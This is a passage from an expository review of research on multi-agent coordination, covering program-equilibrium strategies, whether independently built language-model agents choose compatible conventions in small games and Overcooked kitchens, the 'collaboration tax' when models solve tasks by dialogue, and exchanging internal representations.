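Copying a random player is not enough when a player has to punish the right person. In another of their games, Alice can punish only by moving 3 points from Bob to Carol or from Carol to Bob. If she simulates Bob and sees him defect, he may have defected first, or he may be responding to a defection by Carol in his own simulation. If Alice guesses wrong, she gives the 3 points to the player who defected first.

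Cooper and colleagues solve this by giving all the programs the same list of random numbers between 0 and 1. Suppose ε is 0.1 and the list starts 0.6, 0.3, 0.8, 0.05. Alice counts three numbers before the first one below ε. She then runs every program, including herself, three times, with the first three, two and one numbers removed from the list. The programs in these runs count zero, one and two numbers, all fewer than Alice's three, so the simulations always get shorter and eventually stop. Alice has a record of what everyone did at three earlier steps, and can see who defected first.

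With such a list, simulation can sustain any outcome that gives each player more than it could secure while being punished. The number of runs still grows exponentially with the count, and for small ε the average running time is infinite. Most of the runs are duplicates, however, so the average becomes finite if the programs store and reuse the results.

The shared list is also common ground, like the random seed that Other-Play agents can use to break ties. Some games do not need it. In the game with targeted punishment, private random numbers are enough if ε is below 1/6, because each player's payoff is a sum of separate contributions, one from each player's action. Cooper and colleagues proved that in other games, no simulation-based programs can sustain full cooperation without the shared list, at least if no program can punish others by refusing to halt.

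Their example has three pirates with 30 gold pieces. If all cooperate, each gets 10. A lone defector gets 14 and the others get nothing. The other two can prevent this only if both hire a lawyer, and then everyone gets 9. Suppose the first pirate's program defects three quarters of the time, depending on its private random numbers. With the programs that Cooper and colleagues designed, each of the others detects this at most three quarters of the time, independently, so both hire a lawyer at most 9/16 of the time. The first pirate then averages 10.75, more than the 10 it gets by cooperating. If the others punish it by defecting instead of hiring lawyers, it still averages 10.66.

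### What the programs must still have in common

All of these results assume that each program reads the code its opponent actually runs. *Robust Cooperation* calls perfectly reliable exchange of source code one of the most artificial parts of the setup. If Bob's designer shows Alice the code of FairBot but runs a program that always defects, Alice correctly proves that FairBot would cooperate, so she cooperates and gets 0 because her actual opponent defects.

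The agents must also agree on what the code means. In version 2 of the programming language Python, 7/2 is 3 because dividing whole numbers drops the remainder. In version 3, it is 3.5. If Bob's program cooperates only when 7/2 is greater than 3, it cooperates under version 3 and defects under version 2. If Alice assumes the wrong version, she can read every character correctly and still be wrong about what Bob will do.

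The agents also need to agree on what the names of the actions mean. In the story behind the Prisoner's Dilemma, two suspects decide whether to confess, and confessing counts as defecting. If Bob uses "C" for "confess" and Alice reads it as "cooperate", a proof that he will output C could lead her to cooperate with a defector. Agents that read each other's programs don't have to translate all their concepts, but they still need to identify the game's actions and payoffs in the same way.

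A program that relies on proofs needs a formal description of the other's programming language. Peano arithmetic can express what any program computes, so Alice and Bob don't have to be written in the same language, but someone has to supply the description. A program that relies on simulation needs an interpreter to run the other's code, along with all the inputs the other program will use. If Bob's choice depends on the time of day, simulating him a minute early may give the wrong answer.

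Interpreters can also make simulation extremely slow. Suppose Alice and Bob use different languages, and each interpreter takes ten times as long as running the code directly. When Alice simulates Bob simulating her, the inner program runs 100 times slower, and one level further down it runs 1,000 times slower. Each further level is 1 − ε times as likely to be reached as the one before, so the average running time is infinite unless 10 × (1 − ε) is below 1. That requires ε to be above 0.9, but cooperation is an equilibrium only if ε is at most 2/3. The designers could avoid the problem with a common service that runs both languages directly, but they would first have to agree to use it.

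For programs that rely on proofs, a difference in language makes the proofs longer. If Alice's proof system has rules only for her own language, a proof about Bob must first define his language, and may then need several steps to describe a single step of his program. The extra length can change the outcome if Alice's search has a fixed limit, but not if it is unlimited, since a longer proof is still finite. Suppose Alice considers proofs of up to a million characters, and a proof that Bob cooperates would take 800,000 if he were written in her language. If translation adds 300,000, she finds no proof and defects. Bob then cannot prove that she cooperates, because she doesn't, so he defects too, however high his own limit is. Both get 1 instead of 3, even though each would have cooperated with a program in its own language.

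A limit that grows with the length of the other program, as in Critch's theorem, allows for some of this. But length only roughly indicates how hard a program is to analyse, since a few lines of code can start a calculation with a trillion steps. As Critch and colleagues point out, FairBot gives nothing to a partner whose code is too tangled to analyse, even if that partner would have cooperated. Designers who expect to meet FairBots therefore have a reason to write programs that are easy to verify, in a language that others' proof systems already cover.

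## Do independently built language-model agents choose compatible conventions?

Agents built on language models can seldom read each other's code, but their developers trained them on much of the same public text, so they may lean towards the same choice where several would work. Two studies from November 2026 reached opposite conclusions about whether this is enough. Hayler and colleagues found that leading models often fail to coordinate even in very small games, and proposed that developers give their agents a short written principle to follow. Chirra and colleagues found that newer models write policies that work well with strangers, and credited the general rise in capability. If Chirra and colleagues are right, developers can rely on better models; otherwise, developers will have to agree on a principle.

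### Incompatible codes in small games

Hayler and colleagues used nine games, each isolating one difficulty. In one, two players must swap ends of a tunnel that is too narrow in places for both. In another, they must cross a bridge that collapses if both stay on it for more than one turn. The researchers told each model that it would play with independently produced partners and should try to score well with them.

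The table shows the average scores of code agents in Cat and Dog, where Alice can signal to Bob with a light or give up points to take down the wall between them. Taking down the wall always results in a score of 5.

| Model | Both roles from one program | Two programs by the same model | Programs by different models |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Gemini 3 Pro** | 10.00 | 10.00 | −1.63 |
| **GPT-5.2** | 9.58 | 9.54 | −3.03 |
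| **Grok 4.1 Fast** | 10.00 | 3.33 | 0.68 |
| **DeepSeek V3.2** | 10.00 | −3.33 | 0.26 |
| **Claude Opus 4.5** | 9.17 | −7.50 | 1.20 |

The middle column is based on only three pairs per model, but Gemini and GPT-5.2 were clearly consistent with themselves. When paired with programs by other models, both scored below 0, the average Bob would get by guessing at random.

Many of the programs relied on order. Some put "cat" before "dog" and "on" before "off" and paired the first items, so turning the light on meant a cat. Others treated "off" and "on" as 0 and 1, so leaving it off meant a cat.

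The text agents choose one move at a time, and each model faced the same position 100 times. Playing Alice, Grok 4.1 Fast, Ministral-14B and Qwen3-Max-Thinking turned on the light no matter which animal they saw, so Bob could learn nothing from it. Two smaller models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, took down the wall instead.

Hayler and colleagues also told the models that their partner was an identical copy. A model with a stable idea of the natural code could then have used it and scored 10. GPT-5.2 had been taking down the wall about 75 per cent of the time. When told its partner was a copy, it did so about 5 per cent of the time and otherwise turned the light on for both animals. It behaved as if it and its copy shared a code, although they had none.

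### How wording changes the choice

Renaming the signals does not change the payoffs in Cat and Dog, so it should not change how an agent plays. When Hayler and colleagues replaced "light on" and "light off" with a red and a blue light, the GPT models took down the wall more often, and Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think took it down less often. Qwen3-14B also ended the game early more often, and this effect was stronger when the researchers translated the game into German.

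Translation can also reverse a convention based on the alphabet. "Cat" comes before "dog" in English, but "Hund" (dog) comes before "Katze" (cat) in German. If two agents both match the first animal with the first signal, but one reads a website in English and the other reads it in German, they would give that signal to different animals.

Names can also help agents coordinate. In a game called Tiny Hanabi Fixed, the first player holds card 1 or 2 and chooses A, B or C, and the second player sees the choice and responds. A and C can serve as a code for the two cards, which earns 10 if both players read it the same way. B needs no code and earns 8. Most of the models' programs used A for card 1 and C for card 2, and pairs of programs written by different models averaged 9.53. Earlier methods for zero-shot coordination can't use the names, so they earn only 8.

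The original Tiny Hanabi has slightly different payoffs, and only the reverse code, A for card 2 and C for card 1, always earns 10. Some programs still followed alphabetical order, even though having a single best policy should make the game easier, and the average for different models fell to 6.48, below the safe 8. In a similar test, one lever paid slightly more than the others and another had a big red arrow. Either lever would have worked if both players had chosen it, but Claude Opus 4.5 chose the arrow in all six runs, while Gemini 3 Pro reliably chose the higher payoff.

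Text agents did best when a signal got its meaning from a resemblance. In the Hint-Guess game, one player shows a card to indicate which of the partner's cards is the target. Four newer models gave the hint a person would give every time in three of the four kinds of situation, and 94 per cent of the time in the hardest. Shared knowledge of how people communicate was evidently enough for this game.

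### More reasoning has mixed effects

In self-play at Cat and Dog, GPT-5 mini scored 3.23 points at low reasoning effort but only 0.86 at high effort. The light in the game has no agreed meaning, and the extra reasoning made the model more likely to invent a convention for it and assume that its partner would adopt the same one.

Some larger models improved when run at high effort instead of low. Claude Opus 5 went from never taking down the wall to doing so 74 per cent of the time, and Grok 4.5 went from 26 to 49 per cent. GPT-5.6 Sol rose only from 6 to 11 per cent, well below the older GPT-5.2.

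Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026), in *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, also found no clear benefit from reasoning. They gave models a game in which players try to choose the same answer without communicating, using questions that earlier researchers had put to about 50 people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. When told to coordinate, the models did about as well as people on the Amsterdam questions and clearly worse on the Nottingham ones. With more reasoning, GPT-oss-120B often wrote an elaborate justification and then picked the first answer on the list, although the researchers had shuffled the lists. A short instruction to choose the answer most culturally relevant to humans worked much better, raising the models to human level or above on both sets.

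### A shared definition of coordination-friendly play

Hayler and colleagues' principle is also a short instruction, which they call a "coordination-friendly definition". Their hand-written version rules out any action that depends on an arbitrary convention. The agent has to check whether an equivalent code could replace the one it plans to use, and whether two players in identical positions could swap roles. This puts the idea behind Other-Play into ordinary language, so designers do not have to list each game's symmetries.

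In Cat and Dog, the definition worked perfectly for text agents. Grok 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.2 played in every combination, and all 16 pairings scored exactly 5 in each of their five games. Without the definition, some pairings averaged −1. Showing the models examples of good play from three other games did not fix these low scores.

The definition can also make agents too cautious. In a ten-round game like Cat and Dog, two copies of Grok 4.1 Fast averaged 95.8 points without the definition and 50 with it, because they chose the safe option in every round and never established a code. Without the definition, GPT-5.2 failed to form a code in 16 per cent of its games. The definition prevented these failures but lowered GPT-5.2's average from 82.7 to 50.

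On the fragile bridge, Grok's failure rate rose from 14 to 30 per cent because each copy waited for the other to go first. Its average score still improved, from −150 to −16, since a collapse loses 1,000 points and waiting loses 1 point per turn. Whether waiting is better than risking a collapse depends on the task. Hayler and colleagues mention a video of two Waymo cars at a narrow passage, each trying to give way to the other, which avoids a crash but leaves both cars stuck.

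Code agents benefited less from the definition. In Cat and Dog, it raised the average for programs by different models from −0.51 to 4.46, but it made little difference outside that game and the one with the red arrow. The programs tended to follow the definition in the main case and overlook unusual cases.

The researchers then had a language model revise the definition repeatedly and kept the changes that raised cross-play scores in Cat and Dog and the bridge game. The resulting definition is about a third as long as the original and contains an instruction to prefer actions that would still make sense if the partner interpreted the situation differently. It worked better than the hand-written version when Grok played as a text agent, but neither version helped in a small form of Hanabi.

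### Policies that models test and revise

Chirra and colleagues gave newer models up to two hours to write a policy as a program, test it and revise it. The models had the rules and could run test games, but they had no access to the internet or to other models' programs, so they could measure their scores only with partners they had written themselves. Each model produced six programs per game, in separate sessions with differently worded prompts. The finished programs then played without further help from the model.

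These are average cross-play scores in three kitchens from OvercookedV2:

| Kitchen | Self-play training | Best other trained agents | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Demo Cook Simple** | 36 | 112 | 191 | 196 |
| **Grounded Coordination Ring** | −12 | 83 | 150 | 130 |
| **Test-time Wide** | −30 | 23 | 177 | 218 |

In Demo Cook Simple, only one player can see the recipe, and the other can work it out from the first ingredient in the pot. In the Ring kitchen, a player can give up some reward to display the recipe. Test-time Wide is harder because the players have to agree on the meaning of signals during the game. The coordination-friendly definition made agents too cautious in this kitchen.

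Pairs of programs written by models from different families also beat the best earlier cross-play score in every kitchen and version of Yokai that Chirra and colleagues tested. The strongest pair combined programs by GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, which come from different companies. Some pairs still scored lower than either program did when paired with a copy of itself.

The programs succeed partly because they adapt. In one program by Fable, a player who knows the recipe puts markers on counters to communicate it. If the pot stays empty for 20 steps, or the cook adds the wrong ingredient, the player tries another arrangement of markers, up to four times in a game. In another of Fable's programs, the cook considers 17 explanations of its partner's signals, including that the signals mean nothing, and updates each explanation's probability after deliveries. These explanations resemble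 the list of partner types in ad hoc teamwork, except that the model wrote the list itself.

Fable also wrote alternative partners to test its programs with. Its notes record that one policy could not decode the signals of a partner that used the number of markers rather than their position. Fable revised the policy but could not fix this. The method resembles training with a varied population and has the same weakness, because the real partner may use a code that none of the test partners used.

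### Hanabi and human conventions

In Hanabi, an agent's score depends heavily on its partner. The bot in the table is a program that hobbyists wrote to follow H-Group Level 1, a published set of conventions that human players use. It scores an average of 21.05 when playing with itself.

| Agent | With separately produced agents of its kind | With the bot |
|---|---|---|
| **High-entropy training** | 24.43 | 4.41 |
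| **Off-belief learning, level 4** | 23.76 | 5.19 |
| **Claude Fable 5.1, no conventions stated** | 19.50 | 14.87 |
| **Claude Fable 5.1, conventions stated** | 20.80 | 20.25 |
| **Neural network guided by Fable's program** | 23.98 | 21.69 |

Agents trained by a design rule play very well with others trained by the same rule and badly with the bot. Fable's programs do much better with the bot, even without a description of its conventions, probably because Fable already had some knowledge of them. When Chirra and colleagues tested four models on the conventions, each scored between 83 and 89 per cent on recall.

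Giving Fable the written conventions nearly closed the remaining gap. For the last row, the researchers trained a neural network by self-play while rewarding it for choosing the same moves as Fable's program. The network kept Fable's conventions but played more skillfully than the program, and it scored slightly higher with the bot than the bot scores with itself.

A written convention helps only if the agent can apply it well. GPT-5.6 Luna, a weaker model, averaged 13.82 in self-play without the conventions and 1.54 with them. The partner also has to use the conventions. When paired with bots trained on records of human games, Fable scored 19.34 without the written conventions and slightly lower, 18.17, with them.

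### Why the two studies disagree

The most obvious differences between the studies are the models and the time they had. Hayler and colleagues had models from the generation of GPT-5.2 write each program in one attempt. To separate these two factors, Chirra and colleagues also asked three of their models for a program in a single answer. These are the cross-play scores in Demo Cook Simple:

| Model | Single answer | After revision |
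|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5.6 Luna** | 56 | 85 |
| **GPT-5.6 Sol** | 88 | 174 |
| **GPT-6 Astra** | 151 | 191 |

Revision explains only part of the improvement over earlier trained agents. Revised programs beat single answers in 25 of 30 comparisons, but GPT-6 Astra's single answers already beat the strongest of those agents in nine of ten environments.

The effect of the task remains unknown because Chirra and colleagues did not run their coding agents on the nine small games. In Cat and Dog, Bob gets one signal and one guess, so the players discover a misunderstanding too late to correct it. A kitchen game lasts for hundreds of steps, so players can notice a mistake, such as a wrong ingredient in the pot, while they are still playing. The kitchen's layout can also settle who does what, for example when only one player can reach the plates.

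Both studies tested GPT-5.6 Sol. As a text agent playing Alice, it relied on the light in 89 per cent of trials even at high reasoning effort. As a coding agent, it produced kitchen programs that scored far above earlier methods. The comparison is loose because acting move by move differs from writing a program, but it suggests that using a newer model does not by itself solve the problem of a single ambiguous signal.

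The studies also disagree less about explicit principles than they seem to. Chirra and colleagues told their agents not to assume that partners used the same conventions, and to avoid private conventions that work only with a copy of themselves. These instructions are close to a coordination-friendly definition. Hayler's code agents received a milder warning that incompatible conventions often cause failure.

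When Chirra and colleagues told models to maximise only their self-play score in the six kitchens, more capable models scored higher in self-play, but the gap between self-play and cross-play widened because they were better at exploiting specialised conventions that strangers did not share. The researchers also changed how the final program was chosen, so the instruction may not account for the whole effect. Even so, greater capability did not make the agents compatible when their instructions gave them no reason to be. A principle such as "avoid private conventions" seems necessary, and more capable models are better at acting on it without becoming too cautious.

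### How different are these models?

GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 come from different companies, but they may be more alike than this suggests. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) compared how more than 70 language models answered open-ended requests and found that models from different families often gave very similar answers, sometimes with long identical phrases. *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) found the same pattern in most of 13 languages, so asking in another language does not make the models independent.

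Models also make similar mistakes. On one set of questions in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when their companies and architectures differed. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the correlations between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions were 0.74 to 0.82. Possible causes include overlapping training data, similar architectures and similar training on human feedback.

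Some of this similarity may come from the way researchers measure it. *Artificial Hivemind* counted two answers as converging if their similarity score was above 0.8. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) found that 20 to 32 per cent of answers with different ideas also passed this threshold because they responded to the same request. The original pairs passed it two to three times as often, so there may still be a real effect. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) points out more generally that models can agree "too much" only relative to an expected level of agreement, which researchers can choose in different ways.

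Even a strong resemblance may not be enough for a convention. Suppose two models playing Cat and Dog read the light the same way with probability p. Using the light is then worth

10p − 10(1 − p) = 20p − 10

points on average. This beats the 5 points from taking down the wall only if p is above 0.75. At 60 per cent agreement, the light is worth just 2 points. Models can therefore resemble each other closely and still do better without a signal. Aharon and colleagues found that models from one family agreed more than a mixture of families, so differences between developers do survive.

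In the kitchens, the programs need less exact agreement because they can correct misunderstandings. To check whether the models had memorised solutions, Chirra and colleagues asked them about the six kitchens. Fable named all six, while GPT-6 Astra could name none. The researchers also designed two new kitchens, where Fable's programs scored 64 and 75 in cross-play, compared with 31 and 36 for agents trained by self-play.

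This is good evidence against memorised solutions, but it does not rule out shared habits. Two models that have never seen a kitchen may still have learned from the same text that a cook should start a dish to show a partner what to make. Chirra and colleagues acknowledge that such knowledge may help, and point out that people also rely on it when they cooperate with strangers. A robot trained only in simulation, or a language model trained on very different text, may not share this knowledge.

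### Separating capability, instructions and shared training

To separate these explanations, researchers could run the same older and newer models on both the small games and new kitchens, with and without a coordination-friendly definition, and with and without time to revise. The agents would otherwise get the same neutral instructions.

Each agent would also get its own random names for the actions, signals and ingredients. One agent might see "blick" and "dorn" where its partner sees "tave" and "mip", so neither alphabetical order nor the meanings of the words could help them match. With these names, two agents that each used a consistent code in Cat and Dog would read the light the same way half the time, and a higher rate would show that the renaming had missed some shared cue.

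Random names would not remove shared ideas about how to cook or write programs. To remove those, researchers would have to train models from scratch on two collections of text with as little overlap as possible, with at least two models per collection. They could then compare pairs trained on the same collection with pairs trained on different ones, choosing models with similar self-play scores. This would be expensive, because the models would have to be good enough to write working programs. In Test-time Wide, GPT-5.6 Luna's programs averaged only 4 points in cross-play, and scores that low would leave little room for a difference between the two kinds of pair.

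If the newer models did equally well with and without the definition, even with partners trained on different text, capability would be enough for agents to choose compatible conventions. If they did well only with the definition, developers would need to agree on one. If cross-play scores fell sharply when the partners were trained on different collections of text, much of GPT-6 Astra's success with Claude Fable 5.1 would probably be due to the training text they share.

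## What goes wrong when different language models solve a task by talking?

Two agents that can exchange messages can ask each other what a signal means instead of guessing. Most language models also share English, so they may seem to have all the common ground they need. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Collaboration Tax* that developers often assume a group of capable models with clear roles will do better than any one of them.

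The opposing view is that two agents that share a language still have to work out which cell, date or file a word refers to each time they talk. This view draws on research into grounding in human conversation, which Herbert Clark and Susan Brennan described in 1991.

If language is enough for models to cooperate, two models should do about as well together as one does alone. If they do worse, differences between them may not be the only cause, because a model may also do worse when it talks to a copy of itself. Copies have the same architecture and training, so only the extra loss in mixed pairs can come from differences between the models.

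### Solving a maze with half a map

To measure how much models lose by talking, Davidson and colleagues used mazes with six rows and six columns, walls in about 30 per cent of the cells and a shortest route of seven to nine steps on average. The researchers gave one model the whole maze, then gave one model both half-maps, and finally gave each half-map to a separate agent. The two agents could write whatever they liked for up to 50 turns. The score was

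(a − b) / a,

where a is the length of the shortest route and b is the distance left from the last valid position. A pair that gets within two steps of the goal on an eight-step route scores 0.75.

Nearly all the models did clearly worse when they worked with a copy of themselves, but only about a third did clearly worse when they had to combine two half-maps alone. GPT-5's performance hardly dropped, and it scored 0.99 with a copy. GPT-4.1 mini scored 0.39 with a copy and reached the goal in about 1 per cent of its attempts.

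The two Grok-3 copies that confused rows with columns had another problem. The first copy reported that both (1,2) and (2,1) were open. It could see (1,2), but its map did not show (2,1), where the second copy's map had a wall. If the copies had agreed to write the row first, the second would have understood the report about (1,2) correctly and could have seen that the report about (2,1) was false. It would still have had to object to the false report.

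Some models do much more than others to prevent such confusion. When OpenAI's o3 opens a conversation with a copy of itself, it sets out a coordinate system, gives the starting position, requests the missing cells and proposes a next step. GPT-4.1 mini explains the symbols on the map and little else. Paired together, the two models scored 0.77 when o3 opened the conversation and 0.62 when GPT-4.1 mini did. In one conversation that GPT-4.1 mini opened, o3 partly copied its partner's style and no longer tried to establish the whole map.

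In another experiment, o3 wrote only the first message, and the researchers then replaced it with a copy of the weaker model it was talking to. This substantially improved the scores of both GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, even though o3 had seen only half the map and could not have given them the solution. o3 helped less when it joined later, especially after a long exchange between the two weak copies.

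Davidson and colleagues also had language models label 50 conversations from each of 53 pairings for signs of grounding. Each agent could earn one point for establishing the start and goal, one for sharing its map and one for trying to merge the maps. The pair could earn two more points for merging the maps at the beginning, or one for merging them gradually. Pairings with more grounding points scored higher in the maze (correlation 0.69). Planning more than three moves ahead also went with higher scores, but only when the agents had done some grounding first. These are correlations, and better models may ground more, plan further ahead and score higher without one causing another. The experiment with o3's opening message is stronger evidence because the researchers changed the message themselves.

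### Four stages at which conversations fail

Sun and colleagues extended this approach to 32 tasks, including mazes, family trees, logic puzzles and meeting schedules. They define a model's collaboration tax as

(score alone with all the information) − (score of two copies with part of it each).

They measured the tax for 11 models from seven providers, with 50 runs per model and task. On average, working as two copies cost a model 28 per cent of its solo score. To find out where the loss came from, they also gave both partial views to one model:

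| Type of task | One model, full information | One model, both partial views | Two copies, one view each |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Spatial** (e.g. mazes) | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.43 |
| **Relational** (e.g. family trees) | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.70 |
| **Constraints** (e.g. schedules) | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.74 |

A single model lost little performance when merging the two views. Most of the loss appeared only when two agents each held one view and had to talk, so an inability to solve the problem does not explain it.

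The researchers collected 700 descriptions of failed conversations, sorted them into 16 groups, and assigned each group to one of four stages. These are examples from conversations between copies:

1. Grounding: an agent should only make claims that it can trace to one of the two views. One copy of Claude Sonnet 4.5 swapped the rows and columns of its own street map, so it reported a wall at (1,3) that was really at (3,1). Its partner never questioned the list of walls, and the pair planned their route around it.
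2. Querying: the agents should ask for facts they lack. Two copies of GPT-4o mini took turns announcing clues to a logic puzzle, but neither asked the other for one. They got one of 12 answers right.
3. Integration: the agents should combine both views before proposing an answer. Two copies of DeepSeek-V4-Pro agreed on the first step through a maze and ended the conversation after four messages, without ever putting their maps together.
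4. Re-derivation: the agent that receives an answer should work it out again before accepting it. In another maze, one copy of DeepSeek-V4-Pro drew a combined map with a wall at (3,4), then described (3,4) as open and sent its route through it. It ended the conversation in the same message, so its partner had no chance to object.

Two thirds of failed conversations went wrong at more than one stage. About 13 per cent went wrong at none of the four stages, so the four stages do not explain every failure.

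To test whether these behaviours cause the loss, Sun and colleagues added an instruction for each stage. The agents had to cite a source for every claim, ask a specific question in their second message, write out the combined facts before proposing an answer, and redo their partner's work before finishing. Together, the instructions recovered 38 per cent of the loss, give or take 14 percentage points. The agents wrote longer messages but took fewer turns (15.9 on average instead of 18.2), so extra turns do not explain the improvement.

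The instruction to redo the partner's work seems to have mattered most. Without it, the other three instructions recovered only 10 per cent of the loss. Leaving out the instruction to combine facts made almost no difference. The margins of error are wide, but the result makes sense, because an agent that recalculates an answer will often notice that a fact is missing.

Hernandez and Wilson (2026) saw similar problems in *PARLEY*, where pairs of GPT-4o copies working on four kinds of puzzle often repeated a strategy that had already failed. Giving the agents instructions based on the failures the researchers found raised the success rate from 60.5 to 70.5 per cent. In *Communicating about Space* (2026), human pairs who started to reason wrongly recovered in 79 per cent of conversations, while the best model, Gemini 3 Pro, recovered in 28 per cent.

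### What mixed pairs lose on top of this

All four stages can fail between exact copies, so removing every difference between two models would not make their conversations reliable. Mixed pairs may still fail more often. Davidson and colleagues estimated that the odds of a disagreement were 40 per cent lower between copies than between different models of comparable strength. If a mixed pair had a 50 per cent chance of disagreeing, for example, copies would have about a 38 per cent chance. When they did disagree, copies and mixed pairs were about equally likely to be arguing about strategy or the meaning of a message.

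Fewer disagreements do not necessarily mean better results. When Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly rejected a move in one maze, Grok-3 mini went back over the map with it until Gemini corrected its mistake. A more agreeable partner would have accepted the objection. In the simulated tasks of *Embodied Multi-Agent Coordination by Aligning World Models Through Dialogue* (2026), talking reduced conflict between agents but also made them less successful, because they based plans on objects that neither had seen.

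In the maze task, mixed pairs did not generally score worse than pairs of the same model. Davidson and colleagues tested every pairing of Grok-3 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1. Same-model pairs averaged 0.67 and mixed pairs 0.74. Much of this difference comes from Claude Sonnet 4, which scored only 0.48 with a copy of itself. The two copies sometimes kept confirming the previous move, or explored separately in a way the grading system could not follow. Without Claude, same-model pairs averaged 0.74 and mixed pairs 0.75.

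Sun and colleagues paired a weak model, GPT-4.1 nano, with each of three strong models (GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro). When paired with copies of themselves, GPT-4.1 nano scored 0.35 and the strong models scored between 0.80 and 0.93. The mixed pairs scored between 0.71 and 0.76, closer to the strong model's score than to the weak one's. However, the paper's appendix describes the same-model figures as the scores of single models working alone. If so, the mixed pairs would compare even better with same-model pairs, because two copies usually score lower than one model alone.

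Which model spoke first made little difference in these pairs. GPT-5 and GPT-4.1 nano did slightly better when the weaker model went first, scoring 0.76 instead of 0.71. The advantage of letting the stronger model start may therefore depend on the task or the models.

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) report in *Guided Collaboration in Heterogeneous LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* that a strong and a weak model sometimes do worse together than two weak models. They attribute this to weak models ignoring or misreading the strong model's complicated reasoning. If they are right, the problem comes from a difference in ability, and two equally capable models from different companies might not have it.

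### Bomb disposal and survival games

In the video game *Keep Talking and Nobody Explodes*, one player sees a bomb and the other has the manual for defusing it. In *GPTNT*, Parekh, McCallum and colleagues (2026) tested all 25 pairings of five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on bombs with a single puzzle. Pairs made of two copies of the same model defused an average of 24.4 per cent of the bombs, and mixed pairs 20.0 per cent. Within each group, the five models appeared equally often in each role, so the mixed pairs did not simply contain weaker players.

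Even so, a gap like this can appear without any misunderstanding between the models. Suppose a pair's chance of success is the product of its members' skills, and one model has a skill of 0.8 and the other 0.2. Two copies of the strong model succeed 64 per cent of the time and two copies of the weak one 4 per cent, for an average of 34 per cent. A mixed pair succeeds only 16 per cent of the time, because every such pair includes the weak model. The same rule, applied to the five models' average scores in each role, predicts success rates of 22.4 per cent for copies and 20.5 per cent for mixed pairs. Differences in skill could therefore explain a little under half of the gap that Parekh and colleagues found.

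A survival game provides clearer evidence that mixing models can hurt coordination. In *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents*, Tessera, Szecsenyi and colleagues (2026) had teams of three agents explore, trade, build and fight. Some tasks required agents to act at the same moment or one soon after another. All six mixed teams scored lower on coordination than the same models averaged when each was teamed with copies of itself. The mixed teams scored 3.3 percentage points lower on average, against a baseline of about 9.6%. On tasks that did not require coordination, they scored 1.1 points higher on average.

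One of these teams combined GPT-5.4 with Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.6 27B. It scored about 3.7 on coordination, while teams made up of copies of a single model scored 4.2 for GPT-5.4, 8.8 for Gemma and 7.2 for Qwen. The mixed team did worse than three copies of its weakest member, so multiplying skills cannot explain its score. But the gap between those two scores is well within the margin of error, and the researchers ran each mixed team only 10 or 20 times.

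Scores also depended on which model played which role. A team of Gemini 3.1 Pro and two Gemma models scored 5.0 on coordination when Gemini was the warrior and 8.6 when the researchers rotated the roles and made Gemini the miner. The models averaged 11.9 when teamed with copies of themselves, so rotating the roles closed more than half of the gap without changing the team's members.

### Comparing equally capable models

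The two best models in the survival game, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, are older than the GPT-6 and Claude Fable models that wrote the Overcooked programs. Newer models may lose less by talking. In Sun and colleagues' tasks, the loss shrank as models became more capable, and two of the strongest models each did slightly better on constraint tasks when paired with a copy of themselves than when working alone. But general ability does not reliably predict how well a model coordinates. At the hardest setting of the survival game, GPT-5.4 ranked second of 13 models on ordinary tasks but tied for tenth on coordination.

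To measure how much the differences between two models reduce their performance as a pair, researchers would have to choose models that do equally well alone, when paired with a copy of themselves, and in each role. Every pair would get the same puzzles, instructions and turn limit, and each model would open half of the conversations. The researchers could compare three kinds of pairs: exact copies, models that one company trained separately by the same method, and models from different companies.

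They could also repeat the test with a fixed coordinate system and vocabulary. If the extra loss in mixed pairs disappeared, incompatible conventions would be the likely cause. If it remained, the cause would probably be a difference in how the models plan or check their work.

Davidson and colleagues' scores allow a rough version of this comparison. In three of their pairings between companies, the two models had similar scores with copies of themselves:

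| Models | Each with a copy | First model opens | Second model opens |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1** | 0.48 and 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.61 |
| **Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-4.1 mini** | 0.36 and 0.39 | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| **Grok-3 and GPT-4.1 mini** | 0.41 and 0.39 | 0.42 | 0.16 |

Pairs of copies of the same model average 0.43, and mixed pairs average 0.39. Nearly all of the difference comes from one case, in which GPT-4.1 mini opened the conversation with Grok-3. Mixing these models lowered scores only slightly on average, but having the wrong model speak first could more than halve a pair's score. None of the models was a strong collaborator even with its own copy, so we can't tell from the table whether the same is true of models that ground their messages well.

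## Can different language models exchange internal states instead of text?

A language model computes thousands of numbers for every piece of text it reads. When it writes a message, it reduces these numbers to words, and the model that receives it has to compute its own numbers from those words. If one model could pass its numbers directly to another, the two might avoid some of the misunderstandings that arise when models solve a task by exchanging text.

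Researchers disagree about how much preparation language models need before they can exchange internal states. Some think that networks trained on similar data represent the world so similarly that a simple map can convert one network's internal states into another's. Agents could then share a representation without anyone having agreed on one beforehand. Others think that engineers must build each map for particular models, and that it may work only on the kind of data used to build it.

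### How alike are separately trained networks?

Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis in 2024. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) summarises it as the claim that increasingly capable models converge towards a shared statistical representation of the world, even if they differ in architecture, training data or type of input.

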